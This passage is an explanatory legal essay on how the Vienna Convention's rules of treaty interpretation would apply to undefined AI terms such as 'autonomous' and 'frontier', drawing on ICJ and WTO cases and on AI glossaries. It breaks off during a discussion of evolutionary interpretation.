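# How the law of treaty interpretation would read undefined technical terms in AI agreements

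## What rules govern the meaning of a word in a treaty?

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Treaties on weapons, trade and the environment often depend on technical words that their negotiators never defined, and governments now negotiating over artificial intelligence (AI) use words such as "autonomous", "frontier" and "safety" just as loosely. When two governments read such a word differently, they need a common method for deciding what it means. Articles 31 to 33 of the United Nations' 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (the Vienna Convention), in force since January 1980, supply most of that method.

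The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly to develop and codify international law, drafted the three articles. By then, courts had endorsed so many maxims of interpretation that a lawyer could find a ruling to support almost any of them, as the Commission admitted in its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966). Jurists also disagreed about whether the text, the parties' intentions or the treaty's purpose should weigh most. The Commission therefore codified only a few general principles. *Art.31 1969 Vienna Convention* (Sorel and Boré Eveno, 2011) describes the result as a compromise between these views, though one that gives priority to the text.

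### The general rule

Article 31(1) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires an interpreter to read a treaty in good faith and give its terms their ordinary meaning, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose.

Good faith rules out underhanded dealing. It also carries a presumption that the parties meant something by their words, as Villiger (2009) explains in *Commentary on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. The ordinary meaning of a word is the sense it normally has. A word may have several ordinary meanings, and they may change over time, so a dictionary rarely settles the question.

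Context narrows the choice of meaning. It includes the rest of the sentence and article, and the whole treaty with its preamble and annexes. Article 31(2) adds two kinds of document made when the parties concluded the treaty: agreements about it among all the parties, and instruments that one or more parties drew up and the others accepted as related to it. A government's statement that no other party accepted does not count as context.

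The object and purpose is what the treaty as a whole aims to achieve. Interpreters usually look for it in the preamble or a general clause near the beginning. If a provision has two possible readings and only one lets the treaty work, the interpreter should choose that one. But the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, held in 1950 that the wish to make a treaty effective could not justify a meaning contrary to the treaty's letter and spirit.

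Article 31(3) brings in material from outside the text, which the interpreter must take into account together with the context:

- any subsequent agreement, meaning a later agreement between the parties on how to interpret or apply the treaty;
- any subsequent practice, meaning later conduct in applying the treaty that shows the parties agree on what it means;
- any relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties.

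Finally, under Article 31(4), a term is given a special meaning, one that differs from its ordinary meaning, only if it is established that the parties intended it. The party relying on the special meaning bears the burden of proof.

An early case shows how these elements apply to an undefined word. In 1922 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, had to decide whether the new International Labour Organisation could deal with farm work. The part of the Treaty of Versailles that set up the organisation referred in places to "industrial" labour, and opponents argued that this excluded agriculture. The Court replied that one must read a treaty as a whole and not determine its meaning from detached phrases. It concluded that the text covered agriculture and that the parties' later conduct under the treaty confirmed this. Sorel and Boré Eveno note that the Court gave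 the negotiating history only a subsidiary role.

### Why the elements have no ranking

In its 1966 commentary, the Commission described interpretation as "a single combined operation", in which the interpreter throws every available element "into the crucible" and the legal meaning comes from their interaction. It deliberately put the heading, "General rule of interpretation", in the singular to reflect this. Some governments that commented on the draft had seemed to fear that courts would treat the order of the paragraphs as an order of importance, so that a plain dictionary meaning could defeat a later agreement between the parties before anyone had looked at it. The Commission rejected that reading and explained that the order was only logical. The text comes first because interpretation starts there, and later agreements and practice follow because they lie outside the text, but they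 are no less obligatory.

At the Vienna conference in 1968, the United States proposed an amendment listing eight factors that would have given interpreters freer access to material outside the text. The conference rejected it by 66 votes to 8, with 10 abstentions, according to Villiger.

The Commission's method requires an interpreter to consider purpose and later practice alongside the wording, but no rule fixes how much each should count when they support different readings. The Commission conceded that interpretation is "to some extent an art, not an exact science". Pellet, in *Canons of Interpretation under the Vienna Convention*, likewise warns that the label "rule" should not conceal how much room for judgment the interpreter keeps. Two competent tribunals could apply Article 31 correctly to the same word and disagree, so any forecast about a word that no tribunal has yet interpreted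 should be modest.

### When the negotiating record counts

Article 32 covers "supplementary means of interpretation". The most important is the preparatory work (*travaux préparatoires*), meaning the negotiators' drafts, proposals and statements. Supplementary means also include the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty and later practice by only some of the parties.

An interpreter may always use this material to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31, but may use it to determine a meaning only if Article 31 leaves the meaning ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a result that is manifestly absurd or unreasonable. The Commission wanted to keep the exception for absurdity narrow and noted that the ICJ had rarely used it.

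The 1966 commentary gives two reasons for ranking the record of a negotiation below the treaty's text. The elements in Article 31 all express what the parties agreed, at the time or afterwards, whereas a draft or a speech shows only what somebody wanted before there was an agreement. Records of negotiations are also often incomplete or misleading. Even so, the Commission did not want a rigid line between Articles 31 and 32, because courts routinely consulted the record to check their conclusions and it thought forbidding this would be unrealistic. In practice, the threshold in Article 32 seldom keeps a judge from looking at the record, but it does restrict the use of the record to overturn a reading that the text supports.

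### Treaties in several languages

Multilateral treaties commonly have several authentic language versions, which carry equal authority. Under Article 33, a term is presumed to have the same meaning in each version. If the versions appear to differ, the interpreter first applies Articles 31 and 32. If that does not resolve the difference, the interpreter adopts the meaning that best reconciles the versions, having regard to the treaty's object and purpose. The parties can avoid this process by agreeing in advance that one version will prevail.

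The Commission considered favouring the clearest language version, or the one the negotiators had worked in, but decided against both because too much would depend on the circumstances. It stressed that a treaty with texts in several languages is still a single treaty with one set of terms.

*LaGrand*, which Germany brought against the United States and the ICJ decided in 2001, is the best-known application. The Court had ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to stop the execution of a German national while the case was pending, but the execution went ahead. Whether such orders are binding depends on an article of the Court's Statute, which refers to measures that *doivent être prises* (must be taken) in the French version and "ought to be taken" in the English. Since the versions did not fully agree, the Court considered the Statute's purpose, which is to let the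 Court settle disputes by binding decisions, and held that its orders are binding.

### Why the rules reach states outside the Convention

The United Nations treaty collection lists 119 parties to the Vienna Convention. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it. The Convention's rules of interpretation still apply to the United States as customary international law, which arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. The International Law Commission (2018) concluded that Articles 31 and 32 have this status and therefore apply between all states, including to treaties older than the Convention. The rulings it cited include *LaGrand* and *Avena*, a 2004 case that Mexico brought against the United States. It also cited the Appellate Body, the World Trade Organization's appeals tribunal.

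The conference adopted Article 31 by 97 votes to none, but Villiger doubts that the vote alone is strong evidence that the rule was already custom in 1969, because seven delegations thought the articles restated existing law and five thought them new. The stronger evidence is that courts dealing with very different subjects all later adopted the same articles.

Article 33's status as custom is slightly less settled. In *LaGrand* the ICJ recognised its fourth paragraph, on reconciling divergent texts, as custom. The Appellate Body accepted the third and fourth paragraphs, and the law of the sea tribunal and the European Court of Human Rights accepted the whole article. The Commission left the question open in 2018. A government that disputed Article 33's customary status today would have little case law to support its position.

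### Treaties and political commitments

Many agreements between governments are political commitments rather than treaties. A political commitment is a statement or pledge that the governments do not intend to be legally binding. The Commission is now working on these documents, which it calls "non-legally binding international agreements". In June 2026, Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented a draft definition of such an agreement as a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such" creates no rights or obligations and has no other binding effects under international law.

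The title of a document does not determine whether it is a treaty. Some governments use "agreement" for treaties and "arrangement" for everything else, but others do not. One side may even regard a document as binding when the other does not. The drafting committee left this problem for its commentary.

Articles 31 to 33 concern treaties, so they do not apply directly to political commitments. These commitments create no legal obligations for a court to define, and a government that departs from them does not breach a treaty. Pellet holds that the same rules apply, with the necessary changes, to gentlemen's agreements and other "soft" instruments. This is a sensible method, since a reader of a summit declaration has few better tools than wording, context and purpose, but using it does not make the declaration legally binding.

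Political commitments can still influence how a treaty is read. Under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions, an interpreter can take a subsequent agreement into account even if it is not binding, as long as it reflects a common understanding of the treaty's meaning that the parties know of and accept. If all the parties later endorsed a non-binding declaration explaining one of the treaty's terms, that declaration could weigh heavily in how the treaty is read.

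### Who interprets, and whose reading binds whom

Foreign ministries and the agencies that carry out a treaty do most of the interpreting, and most readings never reach a judge. One government's reading does not bind the others. Under Article 27 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, a party may not rely on its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. A government therefore cannot defend a breach solely by citing its national definition of a technical word, although legislation that applies the treaty can form part of subsequent practice.

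When all the parties agree on an interpretation, however, lawyers call it authentic interpretation, and Villiger considers it binding because the parties are masters of their own treaty. An agreement among only some of them does not affect the others unless they accept it, openly or tacitly. Villiger also argues that all the parties together may amend or delete a text in this way. The International Law Commission was more cautious. It presumed that parties who agree on a reading mean to interpret the treaty, not change it, and observed that states have not generally recognised a power to amend treaties through practice alone.

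A ruling by an international court or tribunal binds only the states that are parties to the case, and only if they have accepted its jurisdiction. International law has no equivalent of the common-law rule that a higher court's decision governs later cases. The International Law Commission (2025) addresses this in a draft conclusion entitled "Absence of legally binding precedent in international law". Judges still routinely cite earlier rulings, so an interpretation by the International Court of Justice has persuasive force well beyond the parties.

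Many treaties also have a conference of the parties, a regular meeting of the member states that reviews how the treaty is working. The legal effect of its decisions depends first on the treaty. According to the International Law Commission, a decision counts as a subsequent agreement insofar as it expresses agreement in substance on what the treaty means, however it was adopted. Adoption by consensus does not prove that the parties agree in substance, and many decisions only offer a range of practical options.

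Expert bodies, whose members serve in a personal capacity, have whatever authority the treaty gives them. Their pronouncements may prompt the parties to agree on a reading, but a government does not accept a pronouncement merely by staying silent about it. But if one party acts openly on its reading in circumstances that call for a response, the other parties' failure to object may amount to acceptance. The conduct of private companies is not subsequent practice, though it can help an interpreter assess what the parties have done. This limits how far companies' usage can count as evidence of agreement between states, even though companies coin much of the vocabulary of AI.

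### Why negotiators leave technical words undefined

One reason negotiators leave terms undefined is haste. In 1966 the Commission explained that different language versions of a treaty diverge partly because negotiators lack time to co-ordinate the texts and have not reached complete agreement. The Commission was discussing languages, but the same pressures affect definitions. A delegation close to a deadline will spend its remaining time on the obligations rather than the definitions.

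Negotiators may also leave a term undefined because they expect the technology to change. A precise definition can be out of date before the treaty enters into force, and it gives states and companies a specification to design around. The Commission likewise declined to define preparatory work in its own drafting, because a definition might have excluded relevant evidence. In 2026 its drafting committee left the word "practices" out of one conclusion on non-binding agreements, as Fife reports, because practices change and the committee did not want to fix them in their current form. When a treaty leaves a term undefined, a later interpreter has to decide whether the parties wanted its meaning to change with the technology.

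The remaining reason is that governments that cannot agree on a meaning can often agree on a word, and each can then defend the text at home as it understands it. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention had this effect, whether or not anyone planned it. By Villiger's count, seven of the delegations that commented on the draft article shared the Commission's view that all the means of interpretation stood on an equal footing, while 19 believed that it entrenched the traditional text-first approach. No delegation then voted against the article.

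Leaving a word ambiguous because the negotiators disagree about its meaning postpones the dispute and can change who decides it. A court with jurisdiction will presume that the text expresses a common intention and look for one, rather than declare the word meaningless merely because the negotiators disagreed. A government that signed in reliance on its private reading may therefore lose. Proof of a special meaning will be hard to find, since the parties never shared one, and the preparatory work may record little more than their disagreement. Where no court has jurisdiction, each side can keep acting on its own reading for years.

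Few of the AI instruments governments have produced so far would come before a court in this way. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI is a treaty that binds each ratifying state once it is in force for that state. The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) take place under a binding treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but have produced no binding rules on such weapons. Declarations from the international AI summits are political commitments, and the US–China dialogue on AI has created no treaty obligations.

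## Does an undefined technical word take its everyday or its expert meaning?

Article 31 of the Vienna Convention calls for the ordinary meaning of a term in its context, which can be either its everyday or its expert meaning. A treaty that specialists wrote for other specialists may use many words in their technical senses. When the International Law Commission drafted the paragraph on special meanings, now Article 31(4), some members doubted that it was necessary. They argued that the context normally shows when a word is used technically, so the technical meaning becomes the ordinary one for that treaty. Other members wanted the paragraph because it stressed the burden of proof and how strict that proof must be.

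A government can therefore argue for a word's expert meaning in two ways. It may argue that specialists' usage is the word's ordinary meaning in a treaty on this subject, in which case it needs only stronger evidence than the other side. Or it may argue that the parties gave the word a special meaning, and Article 31(4) of the Vienna Convention then requires it to prove that they did. A definitions clause in the treaty is sufficient proof. Gardiner (2015), in *Treaty Interpretation*, treats the Convention's own definition of "treaty" as a special meaning of this kind.

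Without such a clause, an unusual meaning is hard to prove. In the *Eastern Greenland* case of 1933, Norway argued that "Greenland", in documents on which Denmark relied, meant only the colonised part of the island. The Permanent Court of International Justice took the ordinary meaning from maps, where the word referred to the whole island. It held that a party alleging an unusual meaning had to prove it, and found that Norway had not.

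The distinction between everyday and expert meaning hardly matters for some scientific terms. Thirlway (2013) points out in *The Law and Procedure of the International Court of Justice* that their normal use is already precise, whereas most words cover a spectrum of meanings. The difficult cases are terms in between, such as "main channel", which laypeople use loosely and specialists use more strictly but not uniformly. Four disputes show how tribunals treat such terms, and in none did the tribunal decide the case by finding a special meaning under Article 31(4).

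### "Main channel"

The International Court of Justice's *Kasikili/Sedudu Island* (1999) judgment concerned a dispute between Botswana and Namibia over an island in the Chobe River. An 1890 treaty between Britain and Germany had placed the boundary in the centre of the river's "main channel". The Chobe divides around the island, and the treaty gave no criteria for telling which branch was the main one. Botswana said it was the northern branch, which would give it the island, while Namibia said it was the southern.

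Both governments brought hydrologists and agreed on most of the possible criteria for identifying the main channel, but not on how much weight each should have. Botswana relied on depth, width, navigability and flow, and thought it was enough to find the line of deepest soundings. Namibia argued that the main channel was the one carrying the largest share of the river's annual flow.

The Court assumed that the negotiators had meant something precise by adding the phrase to their draft, and it looked for that meaning in technical reference works. It cited a 1986 French dictionary of hydrology, which defines the main channel as the widest and deepest one, and especially the one with the greatest flow. It also cited a 1969 American engineering glossary, which defines it as "the middle, deepest or most navigable channel". The Court saw no obstacle to using present-day science to interpret words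 agreed in 1890, and both governments accepted that the river had not changed much since then.

The Court declined to rely on any single criterion, because the natural features of a river can vary along its course and from one river to another. It considered several:

- **Depth.** Botswana's experts put the mean depth of the northern channel at 5.7 metres, about 2.1 metres more than the southern. Namibia accepted that the northern channel was deeper on average but thought only the shallowest point mattered. The Court found the northern channel deeper on both measures.
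- **Width.** Aerial photographs from 1925 to 1985 and later satellite images showed a wider northern channel outside the flood season.
- **Flow.** Botswana reported mean flows of about 79 cubic metres per second in the north and 42 in the south. Namibia measured 188 in the north and 247 in the south over three days in 1998. The Court said that it could not reconcile the figures.
- **Navigability.** Both channels were shallow, but the northern one offered better conditions. Tourist boats preferred the southern channel because of the wildlife on its banks, which the Court did not count as evidence of navigability.

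The Court compared the channels at low water, because in flood the island disappears and the whole area looks like a lake. This defeated much of Namibia's case, which relied on a far broader southern channel. The Court found that the bed of that channel was largely dry for most of the year, and people had grown crops there. By eleven votes to four, the Court held that the northern channel was the main one under the ordinary meaning of the words.

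Judge Fleischhauer (1999), in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Fleischhauer*, argued that "main channel" had no ordinary meaning. He found no common understanding of it in English, in German or in hydrology, where the experts disagreed even about which criteria were relevant. He called some of the majority's conclusions on the criteria "subjective in nature and without a clear justification". He relied instead on the treaty's object and purpose, which was to separate two spheres of influence by an easily identifiable line. The southern channel runs along a high ridge that stays visible during floods, so he concluded that it was the main one. He conceded that the negotiators' interest in navigation favoured the northern channel, but he gave this no weight because they had wrongly believed the Chobe was a useful waterway.

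Judge Oda complained in his separate opinion that he was "totally lost when reading the Judgment" and quoted its conclusion on ordinary meaning as an example.

Fleischhauer's criticism is hard to dismiss, because the Court had no rule for weighting the criteria. It reached a clear result largely because the criteria it could measure favoured the same channel. If the northern channel had been deeper and the southern one wider, the two glossaries would not have settled the case. But Fleischhauer's own method was no more certain, because it depended on setting aside the one purpose that favoured the other side.

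### "Salted"

*EC–Chicken Cuts* (2005) was a dispute over the customs duty on frozen boneless chicken that Brazil and Thailand exported to the European Communities (EC), the EU's predecessor in trade matters. The chicken contained 1.2 to 3 per cent salt. The EC's tariff commitments set a duty of 15.4 per cent on meat that was "salted, in brine, dried or smoked". In 2002 and 2003 the EC reclassified the chicken as frozen poultry, which carried a duty of €102.40 per 100 kilograms. It argued that "salted" meant salted enough to preserve the meat for a long time. Brazil and Thailand replied that salting only had to prepare the meat, by changing its character.

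Dictionary definitions supported the exporters, since to salt something can mean to season it or to cure it. The WTO's Appellate Body called dictionaries a "useful starting point" that need not decide the matter, and it approved of how the panel that first heard the case had also considered the products' flavour, texture and other physical properties. The EC objected that the Vienna Convention did not provide for a separate study of such "factual context". The Appellate Body agreed that it did not, but thought this made no difference because interpretation is "a holistic exercise that should not be mechanically subdivided into rigid components".

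It then asked whether anything in the context required a narrower reading than the ordinary one. The most important evidence was the Harmonized System, an international classification of goods with explanatory notes, administered by the World Customs Organization. WTO members had used it as the basis of their tariff negotiations on agricultural products. The Appellate Body held that their consensus to do so was an agreement made in connection with the conclusion of the WTO treaty, which made the Harmonized System part of the context under Article 31(2)(a). One note described the meat under this heading as "prepared" and did not mention preservation. But another classed meat packed in salt for transport as fresh, so the mere presence of salt was not enough to bring meat under the heading. None of the notes required that the salting by itself preserve the meat.

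The EC's scientific evidence did not establish its reading of "salted". Its expert said that preserving meat takes at least 7 per cent salt, and that 3 per cent keeps raw, chilled meat from spoiling for only a few days. Even if correct, this explained only how salt preserves meat, not what the negotiators had included under "salted". The EC's own customs rules also counted against it. According to USTR's *Third-Party Oral Statement of the United States* (2004), before the EC concluded its tariff commitments, it had described salted meat as meat impregnated throughout with at least 1.2 per cent salt. The EC added the condition about long-term preservation only in 2003, during the dispute.

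The Appellate Body concluded that meat is "salted" if the salt has altered its character, whether or not it preserves the meat. It said governments could negotiate a preservation test, as long as customs officers could observe the relevant characteristic when the goods arrived. The EC had never specified how long the meat would have to keep. Although no one had to invoke Article 31(4), the EC was in much the same position as a party that does. It wanted a narrower, more technical sense than the dictionaries gave, and it lost because it could not show that the other governments had agreed to it.

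### "Pest", "additive" and the glossaries of international bodies

In *EC–Biotech* (2006), the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EC's delays in approving genetically modified (GM) products. They relied on the WTO's agreement on sanitary measures, which covers measures against risks from things such as "pests", "additives", "contaminants" and "toxins". The agreement hardly defines these words, though it has a note that pests include weeds. The complainants read them broadly enough to cover the EC's approval laws. The EC answered that its laws also protected the environment against risks outside the agreement.

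The WTO panel asked seven international bodies for reference works, glossaries and official documents that might help it establish the ordinary meaning of the terms. The bodies included the World Health Organization, the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets food standards, and the secretariat of the International Plant Protection Convention. The panel took the replies into account "as appropriate". It read "pest" broadly enough to include a GM plant growing where it is unwanted, and found that the EC's main approval laws fell under the agreement.

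The panel reasoned that other rules of international law, like dictionaries, may show how people ordinarily use a term. Used this way, the rules count as information rather than law, so a tribunal can consult them whether or not they bind the governments in the dispute. But it may also ignore them if it finds them uninformative. The EC had cited provisions of two biodiversity treaties without explaining their relevance, so the panel ignored them.

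The panel warned in a footnote, referring to Article 31(4), that definitions in other treaties may be negotiated and may therefore give a word a meaning other than its ordinary one. A negotiated definition is good evidence of what governments accepted for one instrument, but weaker evidence of how specialists use the word.

Some lawyers object to using outside texts this way. Young (2008), in *The WTO's Use of Relevant Rules of International Law*, notes that the International Law Commission did not seem to expect interpreters to look for ordinary meaning in texts outside the treaty's formal context. She also cites a study group of the Commission that called the use of other treaties for this purpose "rather contrived". The criticism applies more strongly to treaties than to glossaries, because a tribunal that uses another treaty as a dictionary avoids asking whether that treaty should apply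 as law. A technical glossary raises no such question, and the International Court of Justice had already used two without controversy over the principle.

### "Scientific research"

In the fourth dispute, the judges declined to define a scientific term. The 1946 whaling convention lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", even though the convention's members have suspended commercial whaling. Japan issued such permits for a programme in the Southern Ocean called JARPA II. Australia argued the programme was commercial whaling in disguise.

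Australia offered a definition of scientific research from its expert witness, the mathematical biologist Marc Mangel. Under this definition, research must have defined and achievable objectives, use appropriate methods (killing whales only if nothing else would work), undergo peer review and avoid harming whale stocks. The Court did not adopt these criteria. It thought they described what one expert considered well-conceived research and did not interpret the term as the convention used it. It also saw no need to devise its own criteria.

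Australia also relied on resolutions in which the International Whaling Commission, the convention's decision-making body, called for non-lethal methods. The Court gave them limited weight. Many had passed without the support of all member states, and in particular without Japan's, so they could not count as a subsequent agreement on the convention's meaning or as practice establishing one. In the resolutions it passed by consensus, the Commission asked governments to consider whether non-lethal methods would be enough, but did not forbid killing whales when such methods were available.

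The International Court of Justice's judgment in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) depended on the meaning of the words "for purposes of". The Court asked whether the design and implementation of Japan's whaling programme were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. This test was objective, so the answer did not depend on Japan's sincerity. The Court added that it was "not called upon to resolve matters of scientific or whaling policy".

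To apply the test, the judges looked at features of the programme they could check, mainly its sample sizes. Japan planned to take about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. The minke target was roughly double the previous programme's, and Japan had not adequately explained the increase. Japan took 853 minke whales in the first season but fell short of the target in every later one, with only 103 in 2012–13. It killed 18 fin whales in seven seasons and no humpbacks, although the research plan depended on comparing the species. Japan maintained that the smaller catch still produced useful results. The Court inferred from this that the targets had been larger than the research needed.

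Japan could also point to only two peer-reviewed papers from a programme that had killed about 3,600 minke whales since 2005, and neither concerned the programme's stated objectives. The Court accepted that the programme's activities were scientific research in a broad sense, but held by twelve votes to four that the permits were not "for purposes of" such research.

In dissent, Judge Owada objected that the reasonableness test had no basis in the convention and drew the Court into judging the merits of the science. He would have asked whether Japan had acted in good faith. By contrast, Gogarty and Lawrence (2017) argue that the Court missed an opportunity to say what counts as science, because it measured the programme only against Japan's own objectives, using a test taken from WTO law. Australia won the case, and its Antarctic Program's *The laws of whaling* also describes the Court as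 shifting its focus away from whether the programme was scientific research.

Later events partly support the critics. Japan started a new Antarctic programme in 2015 with a target of 333 minke whales a year and a more detailed justification. The judgment had left "scientific research" undefined, so opponents of the new programme had to argue about its design again. Japan left the convention in 2019, and no court ruled on whether the new programme qualified as scientific research.

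### How far the pattern goes

When a technical word has no agreed definition, tribunals often decide an easier question instead of defining it. The judges in *Kasikili/Sedudu* compared measurements, and those in *Whaling* asked whether a programme was reasonable given its stated aims. The two WTO cases fit this pattern less well. In *Chicken Cuts* the Appellate Body did describe the category, though too broadly to settle the exact amount of salt, and the *Biotech* panel gave its terms meanings much like dictionary entries. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and the differences between them probably owe a lot to the questions the tribunals faced. *Kasikili/Sedudu* involved a choice between two channels, which calls for a comparison. *Whaling* involved a review of how a government used a discretion, which leaves room for a test of reasonableness, particularly if the treaty contains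 a phrase such as "for purposes of" to support it.

The dissents show the drawbacks of this approach. Fleischhauer found some of the majority's conclusions subjective, and Owada objected that its test had no basis in the convention. But neither supplied a definition. Fleischhauer relied on the treaty's purpose, and Owada on deference to the government concerned. Since even the judges who rejected the majority's substitute for a definition used other substitutes, a future court is unlikely to produce a complete definition of a contested AI term.

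The cases also show the limits of expert testimony. The EC's meat scientist and Australia's biologist were both competent to explain how their fields worked, and the tribunals used technical evidence of that kind. But neither tribunal accepted an expert's standard of good practice as the meaning of the treaty. A computer scientist will probably have more influence when testifying about what a model can do than about what "safety" ought to mean.

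### Which AI glossaries could serve as evidence?

Three publications could serve as the hydrology glossaries did in *Kasikili/Sedudu*. Their different origins affect their weight, and they use the same words differently.

*ISO/IEC 22989* (2022) sets out AI concepts and terminology. It comes from the two main international standards organisations, in which national standards bodies, including those of the United States and China, take part. It most closely resembles the engineering glossary of 1969, because specialists wrote it to make technical communication consistent. Under this standard, a system is "autonomous" only if it can change its intended domain of use or its goal without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system that runs without human intervention only under specified conditions is "automated".

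The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly wealthy democracies, revised its definition of an AI system in 2023. The definition treats autonomy as a matter of degree, and the accompanying memorandum explains it as the extent to which a system can learn or act without human involvement. A drone that picks its own targets within a fixed mission would have considerable autonomy in this sense, but might only be automated in the ISO/IEC sense. Governments negotiated the OECD text, so the *Biotech* panel's warning applies to it. China is not an OECD member and could say, as Japan might have said of the whaling resolutions, that it never agreed to the definition. That would defeat an argument that the definition is a subsequent agreement, but a tribunal could still consult it as evidence of usage.

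The *International AI Safety Report*, which independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio first published in full in 2025, has a glossary written for policymakers. It covers newer terms that neither the OECD definition nor *ISO/IEC 22989* explains, such as "frontier AI", which it describes as particularly capable AI that matches or exceeds today's most advanced systems. Governments nominated an advisory panel for the report but did not negotiate its definitions. The glossary is therefore useful evidence of how experts talk, but because this description refers to "today's" systems, what it covers changes with every edition.

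If a treaty left an AI term undefined and its negotiators had favoured none of these sources, a tribunal applying Article 31(1) would probably consult all three, look for shared elements and turn those into several criteria, as the Court did with "main channel". This prediction is least certain where the sources conflict, as they do on autonomy. It would change if the record showed that all the parties had negotiated on the basis of one glossary. Under *Chicken Cuts*, that glossary could become part of the treaty's context under Article 31(2)(a), and the tribunal would have to consider it.

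## Does the meaning change when the technology changes?

A tribunal interpreting a technical term has to decide which year's usage to apply. Article 31(1) of the Vienna Convention refers to a term's ordinary meaning without giving a date. The tribunal can use the meaning the term had when the parties concluded the treaty (contemporaneous interpretation), or it can read the term to cover what it means or includes when the tribunal applies it (evolutionary interpretation). The choice matters most for a treaty on a technology that changes faster than governments can renegotiate.

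Courts have sometimes kept a treaty term's original meaning and sometimes let it evolve. Guillaume (2009), a former president of the International Court of Justice, surveyed the case law in *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Guillaume* and found it "not always easy to decipher". Guillaume noted that courts consistently say they follow the parties' intentions at the time of the treaty, but reach opposite answers. In 1952 the Court gave the word "dispute", in American treaties with Morocco from 1787 and 1836, the meaning it had at those dates. A tribunal on the Eritrea–Ethiopia border did the same in 2002 with the expressions and place names in the treaties it was interpreting. But in 1997 the Court read a 1977 treaty on the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros dam project on the Danube as open to new environmental standards.

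In 1975 the Institut de droit international, a learned society, agreed, as a compromise, that an interpreter should use the usual methods of interpretation to determine whether a concept keeps the meaning it had when the parties wrote the treaty. The answer depends on the treaty, so a government cannot count on a general preference for old or new meanings.

### The test in *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua*

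The International Court of Justice came closest to a general test in *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* (ICJ 2009). The case concerned an 1858 treaty that gave Nicaragua sovereignty over the San Juan River and Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of it "con objetos de comercio". Costa Rica wanted its boats to be free to carry tourists. Nicaragua first argued that the phrase meant "with articles of trade", which would have limited the right to cargo. The Court rejected this translation because it made the rest of the sentence meaningless, and read the phrase as "for the purposes of commerce".

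The remaining dispute was over "commerce", which Nicaragua said meant buying and selling goods in 1858. It admitted that boats were already carrying passengers profitably on the river then, but maintained that people did not commonly call this commerce. Costa Rica wanted the word to cover nearly all dealings between people, including journeys by officials who brought health care, schooling and policing to villages on its bank of the river.

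The Court accepted neither reading. It agreed that a treaty expresses what the parties intended when they made it, but reasoned that they may have intended a word's meaning to change. As a general rule, it will presume that they did if the word is generic and the treaty is meant to last for a very long period or is "of continuing duration". "Commerce" was generic because it refers to a class of activity. The treaty had no end date and was meant to settle a boundary permanently. The Court therefore applied the present meaning of "commerce". It held that Costa Rican boats could carry passengers, including tourists, as long as someone paid the operator more than a token price. Official boats providing public services fell outside this right, because such services are not commercial even today.

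The Court also treated parties who use generic terms as "necessarily" aware that the meaning is likely to change. It cited no evidence that either government had thought about this in 1858, and inferred their awareness from their use of a generic term. That makes the presumption easy for one government to invoke and hard for the other to rebut.

The presumption came from two older cases. The Court's 1971 *Namibia* opinion concerned the League of Nations mandate under which South Africa had governed that territory. The Court said that concepts in the League's Covenant, such as the "well-being and development" of the people there, were "by definition evolutionary". In *Aegean Sea* (1978), Greece tried to sue Turkey over the continental shelf under a 1928 treaty on settling disputes. Greece had joined that treaty with a reservation excluding disputes about its "territorial status". The continental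 shelf did not exist as a legal concept in 1928, but the Court presumed that the excluded category followed the law as it developed. The category therefore included the continental shelf, and the reservation barred Greece's case.

Both cases concerned words that refer to legal or moral standards. A government that writes "territorial status" into a treaty is referring to whatever the law of territory provides, but "commerce" is an everyday word for an activity. The ICJ explained why reasoning about a reservation could apply to treaty terms, but not why reasoning about legal concepts should apply to ordinary words. Most AI vocabulary is closer to "commerce" than to "territorial status".

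### The judges who doubted the presumption

In his separate opinion, Skotnikov (2009) found no evidence that either government had meant the meaning of "commerce" to evolve. He thought Nicaragua was unlikely to have granted rights over its own river that would expand with the word's meaning. He pointed out that parties can use a generic word in a perpetual treaty and still intend to grant fixed rights. He said the majority had made a "mechanical application" of the cases that favour an evolving meaning and ignored those that favour the original one. In his view, "commerce" in 1858 meant trade in goods. He relied on the main definition in the Spanish Royal Academy's 1852 dictionary, while Costa Rica had relied on a second definition in the academy's dictionaries, which covered dealings between peoples generally.

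Guillaume accepted that courts need presumptions, because treaties rarely state whether their terms may evolve, but doubted that the Court had chosen the right one. The Court could also have presumed that the parties had in mind the law they knew, or that Nicaragua had limited its sovereignty no further than the text required.

Both judges nevertheless agreed that Costa Rica could carry paying tourists. Guillaume thought the drafters of 1858 had probably meant to include paying passengers, since emigrants from the eastern United States were then crossing Nicaragua by river and lake to reach California. Skotnikov relied on subsequent practice. Costa Rican operators had carried tourists for at least a decade without protest from Nicaragua, although it had repeatedly objected to Costa Rican police boats. Since three lines of reasoning led to the same result, the case shows little about how the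 Court would rule if the outcome depended on the presumption.

Bjorge (2014), in *The Means of Interpretation Admissible for the Establishment of the Intention*, defends evolutionary interpretation as a way to carry out the parties' intention. In an example he borrows from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, a congressman votes to protect everyone's fundamental interests equally but does not believe that education is one of them. If a court later outlaws segregated schools, it defeats his concrete intention but serves his abstract one, which Bjorge thinks should prevail.

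This argument is persuasive for a treaty of principles, such as a human rights convention. It is weaker for an exchange of specific concessions, where each government bargained for the details. Bjorge also defines the parties' intention as whatever a correct application of the Vienna rules produces, and concedes that this is nearly circular. We therefore cannot use that definition to determine whether Nicaragua actually consented to an expanding right.

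### A new meaning or a new object?

In *The ICJ and Evolutionary Treaty Interpretation*, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic argues that the Court confused what a word means with what falls under that meaning. "Cruel" meant much the same in 1789 as it does now, but people apply it differently. Americans of that time might not have thought a public hanging cruel, whereas Americans today do.

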